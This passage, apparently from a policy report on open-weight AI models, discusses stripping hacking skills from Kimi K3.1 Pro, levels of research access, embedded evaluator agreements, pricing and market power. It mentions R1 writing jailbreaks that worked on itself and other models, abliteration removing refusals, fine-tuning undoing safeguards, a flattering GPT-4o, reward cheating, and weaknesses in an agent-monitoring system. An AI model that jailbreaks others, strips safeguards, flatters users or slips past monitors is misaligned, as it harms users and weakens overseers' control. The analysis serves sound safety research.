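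The removal also differs from the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* because it probably left in place whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training, in which Moonshot mostly avoided teaching it more about hacking. Someone who wanted the missing skill could supply the kind of practice Moonshot left out, without having to revive hidden knowledge or teach the subject from nothing. Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 similar practice, though with far more computing power than an ordinary criminal has.

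Moonshot could have measured this risk by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks and reporting how much training it took to restore its score to 90.5%. Neither The Indian Express nor The News International mentions such a test. Without one, the 9.5-point drop measures how much weaker the model is at release, but not how long it will stay weaker. The model's size gives some protection because fine-tuning 2.8 trillion weights takes a cluster of expensive machines, but a single group could do it and share the retrained model.

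Other Chinese developers are taking similar steps. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. In October, China's government had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The developers may therefore be responding to a possible ban as well as to the danger. A developer that mainly wants to satisfy a regulator has less reason to check how easily others could restore the abilities it reduced.

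### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of its gain in hacking even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material it found. Moonshot may have missed some, but the more likely explanation is that a model which gets much better at programming also gets better at attacking programs.

Knowledge that helps attackers can also help programmers write secure software. In one common flaw, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. If someone enters a name that is too long, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Programmers need to understand this to avoid or repair the flaw, but attackers can use the same knowledge to choose extra characters that make the program run their instructions. If a developer removed every explanation of the flaw from a model's training data, the model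 would presumably write more programs that contain it.

A developer could try to remove only knowledge of the later steps of an attack, in which the attacker uses a flaw to take control of the computer. Collections of ready-made exploits and malicious software, which Beam's developers left out, are the easiest to remove. But defenders use working exploits too, so the model would become somewhat less useful to them. The rest of what an attacker needs to know, such as how memory, operating systems and networks behave, is ordinary computer science.

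Virology is easier to isolate than software because most users never need it. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document that mentioned two suspicious terms and saw no loss in other abilities. Writing software is one of the main uses of these models, so a filter that broad would ruin a coding model.

Models can also rediscover hacking techniques by trial and error, which they can't do with facts about a virus. A model with a copy of a program can try an attack, see at once whether it worked and try again thousands of times. It can't test in the same way which mutation makes a virus spread more easily, because that takes a laboratory and weeks of work. Removing texts is therefore a much better defence where the dangerous knowledge consists of facts that people had to discover by experiment.

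GRAM does not solve this problem. One of its modules held cybersecurity knowledge, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting cybersecurity text, but the experiment did not test whether the model could still find or exploit a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Casper and colleagues likewise treat attack and defence in computing as an open question.

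Finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separable skills, since GLM-5.3 came much closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Defenders would want this balance. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations check neglected older software. This work mainly requires a model to find and repair flaws. But Zhipu could not fully separate the two skills in training, even though it rewarded the model only for the defensive one.

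## What safety researchers can do with each kind of access

The experiments on data filtering and removable modules needed models that researchers could train and then attack. Supporters of open release often cite research like this as a reason to publish weights. But safety research also depends on things that are not in the weights and that only the developer can supply.

### Five levels of access

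| Access | Studies it permits | Studies it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How often a model refuses, cheats or gives dangerous advice; which prompts defeat its safeguards | What happens inside the model when it does so |
| Output probabilities and fine-tuning through a service | How likely a rare answer is; whether more training weakens the safeguards | Reading or altering internal activity; training on data the service rejects |
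| Full weights | Reading and altering internal activity; unrestricted fine-tuning; repeating old experiments | Retraining the model without the data that may have caused a behaviour |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | When a behaviour first appeared, and whether it disappears if the training changes | How the strongest closed models behave; how people use them |
| Employee-like access inside a company | Unreleased models, training runs, monitoring and incidents | Anything that depends on publishing all the evidence or letting others repeat the work |

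*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls the first level black-box access. Grey-box access adds partial information about a model's workings, white-box access includes the weights, and outside-the-box access covers how the developer built and runs the model. Papers classify fine-tuning differently. The 2024 paper counts it as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. A developer that promises "grey-box access" could therefore mean sharing a few probabilities or letting researchers fine-tune its model.

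Some well-known research on open models needed only the first level of access. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe requests. It also reports that R1 wrote jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that worked on R1 itself and on two smaller open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The researchers could have run these tests through a service, provided it added no filters and did not change the model partway through.

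Sending prompts and reading the replies is a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, and an update raises the rate to once in 100. A tester who makes 100 attempts after the update still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If the service also shows how probable each token was, the tester may be able to detect the increase with a single request, at least when the first few words determine whether the model will comply.

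By fine-tuning a model through a service, researchers can learn how easily further training undoes its safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that found weaknesses this way. However, the developer decides which training data to accept and keeps the altered weights, so researchers can't examine what changed inside the model.

### Reading and altering internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. People with the weights can record and change these numbers as the model generates text.

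*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used this to look for 20 safety-related behaviours in the written reasoning of two open models with about eight billion weights each. One was a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and the other was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The researchers labelled sentences by the behaviour they showed and derived a steering vector for each behaviour, meaning a direction in the activations that goes with it. They then checked each vector on labelled sentences they had held back:

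separation = average similarity to sentences with the behaviour − average similarity to sentences without it

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the vector and a sentence's activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the two averages were 0.35 and 0.10 (invented numbers), the separation would be 0.25. A vector that didn't distinguish the behaviours would have a separation of about zero. The vectors did distinguish them, most clearly in the models' middle layers. The researchers could also use the vectors to steer a model's reasoning towards a chosen behaviour.

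*Chain of Risk* (2026) tested open and closed models by questioning them and having two other models score the replies against 20 safety principles. It then tried to make models safer by comparing the activations behind safe and unsafe replies to the same requests, and steering the models towards those behind the safe replies. Because the developers of closed models do not make activations available, it did this only with open models, using three with at most about seven billion weights each.

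A developer could allow such experiments without publishing anything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers run whatever procedures they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that outsiders often got only black-box access, and that deeper access was rare and at the developer's discretion. With an open model, researchers don't need the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, including work by the interpretability company Goodfire.

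### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1's training in long reasoning. Learning to reason may therefore have made the model less safe. With both sets of weights, researchers can compare the models in detail, but they can't settle the question, because the two may differ in other ways, such as how much safety training each received.

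To test whether the reasoning exercises made the model less safe, researchers would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same data, but leave the exercises out for one copy. If only the copy trained with the exercises became less safe, the exercises would be a cause. This test requires the original data and code, which DeepSeek did not publish in full. O'Brien and colleagues were able to make such a comparison for data filtering, and Anthropic for training that rewarded cheating, because they controlled how their models were trained.

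Fully open models make such experiments possible for outsiders. K2-Horizon's 380 checkpoints would let a researcher test the model at successive stages of training and find roughly when an unwanted behaviour appeared. The researcher could then examine the training data used around that time and retrain from just before that point without the suspect material. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, also come with their training data and checkpoints. However, these weaker models may not show the behaviours that worry people most.

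### Repeating an experiment years later

Anyone who doubts the 2025 results on R1 can download the same, unchanged weights and repeat the experiments, or apply a method developed since. To tell whether the original finding was sound, they also need the original prompts and settings, and enough repetitions to account for the fact that a model's output is usually partly random.

The flattering version of GPT-4o was public for only a few days in April 2025. It is one of the best-known examples of a training fault in a popular product, but outsiders can no longer test it, let alone look inside it for the cause, so they depend on OpenAI's explanation. Withdrawing the model protected users, but a company's control over a closed model can also make it harder for others to study.

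### What a downloaded model leaves out

Open weights do not give researchers access to the strongest models, such as Mythos 5 or the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. A researcher can build a monitoring system around an open model, but this will not show how well the monitoring systems at OpenAI or Anthropic work. Weights also do not come with records of how people use a model. Casper and colleagues warn that the use of open models is hard to track, which makes it difficult to study their risks or weigh their harms against their benefits.

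Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds an objection about timing. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo wants to do this embedded work itself, but its point about timing is sound. It also applies to open-weight models, which outsiders usually get only after they are finished. Checkpoints help outsiders study how a model developed, but they do not show how the company supervised it.

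### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the material and publish their conclusions.

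The terms in the table come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The rest come from the other announcements, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length.

| Agreement | What the assessors study | Limits on publication |
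|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice; six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
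| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are; six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company can also request delays to publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had said in September that it wanted time to fix what assessors found before they published it. Such a delay is reasonable if publication would reveal an exploitable weakness, but harder to justify if the finding concerns the company's conduct.

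METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and they can publicly question redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. However, customer data is off limits, so METR can't freely examine records of real use. The models' architecture is also off limits, so anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can learn more about its architecture than METR may learn about Claude's. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less. SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval to publish.

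OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

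thezvi points out a larger omission, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce can at least take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings.

Assessors also need enough time to use their access. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

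Redaction can make a study harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the embedded arrangement, discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others speed up their own AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Redaction mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where METR found that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

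Embedded assessors can study more important models than most outside researchers can, but readers have to trust them. With open weights, anyone who doubts a result can repeat the experiment.

### Does openness make AI safer?

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter supporting open weights, goes further and suggests that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". It argues that many researchers can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It compares open models to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security.

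The comparison works for faults that users want to fix. If researchers find that an open model writes insecure code, a hospital using it has every reason to install a better version. The comparison works much less well for misuse. Software flaws usually harm the people who use the software, so they want the repair, but someone who wants to misuse a model benefits from the flaw and will keep the old copy. The letter acknowledges that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

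In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The research on internal activity gives this doubt some support, because the same methods can strengthen or weaken a safeguard. Researchers can use the direction associated with refusal to study why a model refuses, but abliteration uses the same direction to remove refusals. Similarly, the jailbreaks that R1 wrote could help developers test their defences or help other people get past them. The research may still be useful despite weak safeguards in open models, because closed developers could apply its findings.

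How much safety researchers can use findings on open models depends on whether those findings carry over to closed frontier models. Many of the experiments use small models. The largest model steered in *Chain of Risk* has about 1/400 as many weights as Kimi K3 and is far from the closed frontier. Two of the three models steered in that paper were distilled from R1, so results about them may not hold even for R1. Researchers can check whether a closed model behaves the same way by asking it the same questions, but only insiders can check whether the same internal mechanism is at work.

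Methods are more likely than particular measurements to carry over from open models to closed ones. Goodfire studied R1 in 2025 and will now use its tools on OpenAI's training runs, which will be a good test of whether they carry over. Studies of small open models may miss failures like the one at Hugging Face, which required strong agents working together on hard tasks. A study of a single eight-billion-weight model answering questions would probably not have predicted it.

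Outside research has led to changes in deployed safeguards, though the clearest example did not involve open weights. In March, METR (2026) reported that an outside tester had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and that Anthropic had since fixed some of them. Research on open models may have influenced closed services in ways their developers haven't disclosed, which makes it hard to credit openness with any resulting improvements.

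The number of people who can take part also depends on the experiment. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics processor, so a student can read and steer its activations. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would need at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus room for the experiment itself. Retraining costs much more. By the usual estimate, training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A processor that managed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second would need almost 16,000 hours, or about $40,000 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. Training two models, one with some of the data and one without it, would cost twice that.

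The letter's "broad community" includes many researchers who can work on small models but far fewer who can work on models near the frontier. The letter partly acknowledges this in its call for governments to give researchers more computing power and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. Without that help, publishing the weights of a very large model mostly benefits well-funded laboratories and companies, though researchers elsewhere can still study its answers through a hosting service.

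The pre-release tests Amodei wants can measure how dangerous a model is, but they cannot show whether releasing it will lead to better safeguards, because that depends on what researchers do with it over the following years. Developers could provide better evidence by disclosing which outside studies led them to change a safeguard and what kind of access each study needed.

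## Competition, prices and concentration of power

Few organisations can afford the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3, but the others can still benefit from its publication because any company with the hardware can sell access to the model.

### How published weights lower prices

A closed developer has to recover its training costs through the price of its service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model cost $100 million, that customers will buy 100 trillion tokens before a better model replaces it, and that each million tokens costs 40 cents in machines and electricity to produce. The developer must then charge $1.40 per million tokens to break even. If it publishes the weights, a hosting company that paid nothing for the training can charge just over 40 cents, and customers can switch to whichever host is cheapest. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer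 to China’s Open AI Models*, this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many models through one interface. Over five months of 2025, closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost 23 cents, according to MIT Sloan. Competition between hosts explains only part of this eightfold difference, since the two groups contain different models.

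Hosts of the same model also charge different prices. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, compared the hosts of six open models. For one small Llama model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. More expensive hosts were generally faster, but price was a poor guide to accuracy. On short tests of multi-step mathematics, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored between 40% and 75%, depending on the host. Some of that spread may be chance, but hosts also run models differently, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save memory. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five points below the best. A buyer who tested the hosts and chose the cheapest good one would typically have paid half what the most expensive host charged.

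Licences can restrict competition. Moonshot's licence for K3, for example, requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which standard permissive licences do not. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights have a standard permissive licence, compared with 29% of American models of that size.

Open models may also force closed developers to charge less. In July 2026, OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic later dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* attributes both decisions to Chinese competition. This is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and models get cheaper to run every year.

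*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years. Prices for flagship models did not fall steadily, because models that reason at length cost far more. This pattern is consistent with open models lowering prices, since they compete hardest in the cheapest class, but better chips and software probably explain much of the fall.

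### Price per token and cost per task

Token prices can be a poor guide to the cost of finished work, as AISI's hacking tests show. The table gives the cost of a 100-million-token run on the simulated company network and the average cost of each short task. AISI calculated that average using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Models compared | 100 million tokens | Each solved task |
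|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 (1.8 times) | $15.17 and $6.12 (2.5 times) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 (71 times) | $12.50 and $0.28 (45 times) |

The ratios differ because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. If the mix of input and output tokens was similar in both kinds of test, GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer tokens per task than Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro used about 60% more than Opus 4.5. The price per token therefore understates GLM-5.2's cost advantage and overstates V4-Pro's. AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models on other companies' servers, so the real costs may have differed.

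Leaving out the tasks that one model sometimes failed favours the weaker model, because failed attempts cost money too. A fuller measure would be

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

An open model can charge less per token than a closed model but cost more per solved task. In a hypothetical example, a closed model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so each solved task costs $2.50. An open model that charges $2.50 per million tokens, uses 800,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per solved task. This calculation assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded is free. If an employee has to check each answer, a model that often fails costs even more per solved task. *MALBO* (2025) gives a real example in which Qwen-3 cost more to run than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite its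 lower price per token.

Both open and closed models can use tokens wastefully. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared eight models on coding tasks and found that some used far more tokens than others on the same task. The models that used more tokens included the open Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder and the closed Claude Sonnet 4. About half of these models' actions on files repeated earlier actions on the same file.

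### Running a model in-house

A company can also buy hardware and run an open model itself. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how long the hardware would take to pay for itself:

months to break even = hardware cost / (monthly price of a service − monthly electricity)

Kimi K2, an earlier and smaller model than K3, needed 16 graphics processors costing $240,000 in total. Running only during business hours, they could produce about 507 million tokens a month. By the study's formula, the same number of tokens from GPT-5 would have cost about $3,600, while electricity for the processors would have cost around $160. The hardware would therefore take almost six years to pay for itself, and by then it would be badly out of date. If it replaced Claude Opus 4, which was much more expensive than GPT-5, it would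 pay for itself in less than nine months. Small models that run on a single $2,000 graphics card paid for themselves within about three months.

Pan and colleagues left out staff costs. If a part-time engineer cost $4,000 a month, running Kimi K2 would cost more than buying GPT-5's tokens, so the hardware would never pay for itself. The calculation also assumes that the machines are busy throughout the working day. At half that load, the time to break even would roughly double.

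Running a model in-house compares even less favorably with paying a company that hosts open models, since the host can share its machines among many customers. At OpenRouter's average of 23 cents per million tokens for open models, 507 million tokens would cost about $117, less than the electricity for running Kimi K2 in-house. That average includes smaller models and many cheap input tokens, so the real gap would be narrower. Still, a company that runs a large model itself usually needs a reason other than price, such as keeping its data private.

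### What the adoption figures measure

Lower prices have helped open models spread, but how far depends on the measure. The table's download figures come from the Manhattan Institute, which cites Hugging Face, and from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). The OpenRouter usage figures come from MIT Sloan, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, and Global Times' *US firms' growing adoption highlights rising competitiveness of Chinese AI models*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but its figures come from the American broadcaster CNBC.

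| Measure | Result | Period | Source | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hugging Face downloads | Chinese models 41%, American 36.5% | February 2025 to February 2026 | Manhattan Institute | Whether anyone used the model afterwards |
| Total downloads of about 1,500 language models | Chinese 1.15 billion, American 723 million | To March 2026 | Lambert and Brand | Other download sites and copies made inside companies |
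| New public models built on existing ones | 69% built on Qwen | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand | Models that companies adapt privately |
| Closed models' share of OpenRouter | 80% of tokens, 96% of revenue | Five months of 2025 | MIT Sloan | Customers who buy directly from developers |
| Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens | 69.1% | 2026 | Tunguz | How much the work was worth |
| Chinese models' share of American companies' OpenRouter tokens | Over 30% every week, up to 46% | From February 8, 2026 | Global Times | Use through other services or on companies' own machines |

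Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. A test program that fetches a tiny model every hour adds 720 downloads a month, while a company that fetches Qwen once and uses it for a year adds one. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), so the totals are poor evidence about large models like K3. Lambert and Brand, whose ATOM Project promotes investment in open models, adjusted downloads for model size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had roughly 17 to 20 times their download target for models of its size, while several well-known Chinese models fell short of their targets.

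OpenRouter measures use more directly, but Frank Nagle, one of the researchers behind the 2025 figures, points out that it attracts people who are willing to switch between models and therefore more receptive to open ones. Open models' rise from about a fifth of tokens to more than two thirds is still good evidence of growth, because both figures come from the same marketplace. Tunguz notes that use jumps when developers try out a new release, so some of the growth may be temporary.

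Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. The Business Times reported that in August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter were Chinese, but users still spent more on American models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the site, found that even very large price differences had only a weak effect on demand. Customers tended to use closed models for valuable work and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work.

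### American companies and Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 to run each one. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

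Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Developers' sales figures would therefore miss these companies' use of Chinese AI, and download counts could understate it, because a model downloaded once could be used for millions of conversations. But the committees' report can't show how common such use is, because they chose Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor as "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

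The chairmen compare Chinese models to the telephone equipment that American carriers bought cheaply from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid 5 billion dollars to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. A cheap model is much easier to replace than telephone equipment if the company knows it is using one. Composer 2 shows that customers may not know which models a product contains, and the committees' proposal for a list of the models inside each product would help them find out.

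A company that gave up Chinese models would also have to accept a weaker open model or, in many cases, pay more for a closed one. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

### Why companies give weights away, and why they stop

Competition between hosts makes it hard for a developer to recover its training costs by selling access to an open model. Companies that publish weights usually expect to gain in some other way.

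Some companies sell things that people need to use the models. Nvidia sells chips to both hosts and closed developers, so it gains from almost anything that makes AI cheaper and more widely used. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who ran Qwen models on their own machines would also need cloud computing for their finished products, according to Jordamøn (2026) in *The open-source runway*.

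Publishing models also builds a developer's reputation and gets outsiders to improve them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By then, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Qwen.

An open release can also hurt a developer's rivals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that strong open Chinese models could make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their enormous investments, The Business Times reported. A developer far behind in sales has much less to lose from falling prices than the leaders do.

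The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage publication. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe publication as a response to China's shortage of computing power. It also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. The House committees say state investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers survive heavy losses. If so, subsidies keep some of today's prices low, and those prices could rise if the support ended. Other hosts could still serve the models already published.

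These reasons can weaken once a model is popular. In September 2025, Alibaba withheld the weights of a major model, Qwen3-Max, for the first time, and it has since kept its most capable models closed. Jordamøn connects this to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) counted all 17 Chinese models in its May survey as open, so it must have left out Alibaba's closed models.

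Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026, only as a service, and promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models without giving a date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. This makes commercial sense because small open models attract developers who may later rent Alibaba's machines, whereas releasing Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion weights would mostly help rival cloud companies. Although it is closed, Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, almost the same as the open GLM-5.2 at $4.40 and less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 5 at $10. Alibaba probably can't charge much more while customers have good open alternatives.

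Meta and OpenAI also publish some models, such as Muse Spark Open and gpt-oss, but keep their best ones closed. The Manhattan Institute complains that American releases are one-off events, which makes it hard for other companies to plan around them. It adds that the leading American companies withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

Chinese developers could stop releasing open models for political reasons. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is moving towards a system in which developers could freely publish basic models, officials would review frontier ones, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

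### Who ends up with the power

If every frontier model stayed closed, a few companies would decide who could use a technology that much of the economy might come to need. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* measures concentration in the market for model access by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five companies of equal size. This sum fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal companies to nearly five. That is a large improvement for the market as a whole, but anyone who needs the strongest models still has very few suppliers.

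These suppliers can also lose control of their own services. In the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios). Customers running a downloaded model could have kept working.

A closed developer can refuse a powerful customer. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Claude's weights had been public, Anthropic could have objected but could not have withheld the model. This power to refuse may reassure people who distrust governments, but it also leaves an important public decision to a private company.

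Open release gives many more people control over existing models, but few organisations can develop their successors. Qwen accounted for 46% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked up to March 2026. In January, DeepSeek and Xiaomi together produced 58% of the open-model tokens in their OpenRouter data. All three are Chinese, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Users would keep the models they had, but those would fall steadily further behind newer ones. Regular releases from American or European developers would reduce this risk. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting American companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable models on a schedule.

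Popular open models can also give a state influence abroad. In July, China launched an international organisation for AI cooperation, just after Moonshot released K3. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would win little support without models that people around the world want to use.

The military benefit to China from publishing Chinese models is less obvious. IANS reports that a Chinese army tender in July required a cyber training facility to use DeepSeek. But the army could presumably have obtained the model from DeepSeek even if the weights had been secret. Publishing American weights, by contrast, would give foreign armed forces models that they could otherwise get only by stealing or copying them.

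In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei writes that his greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. The model would be just as dangerous if nobody else could download it, so banning American companies from using open-weight models would not help.

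Amodei is right that such a ban would not stop a secret military programme, but his claim that publication is irrelevant to this danger is too strong. If Luong's cycle works, publication helps Chinese developers improve, and the army could later benefit from better models. Publication can also weaken a monopoly on advanced AI, though only up to the level of the best published model. If a government's secret model were a year ahead of every open one, other countries could still download useful models, but none as capable as the secret one.

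Amodei would rather restrict large-scale distillation and chip sales to China, and both restrictions would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. He acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Anthropic was valued at 965 billion dollars in May and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so low-priced rivals could cost its investors a great deal.

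Supporters of open weights have just as much at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July letter in support of open weights, and Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on. Google and OpenAI also signed, though Axios notes that both still depend on selling closed models. They gave up little by signing, because they asked Washington not to restrict open models but did not commit to publishing their own best ones.

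## Who can run the models, and whether they can trust them

The July letter supporting open weights argues that they spread AI's capabilities throughout the economy, according to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*. How far those capabilities spread depends partly on who has a machine that can run the models.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of graphics processors. The minimum is easy to estimate:

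memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Developers can store each weight with more or fewer bits. Fewer bits save memory but make each number less precise.

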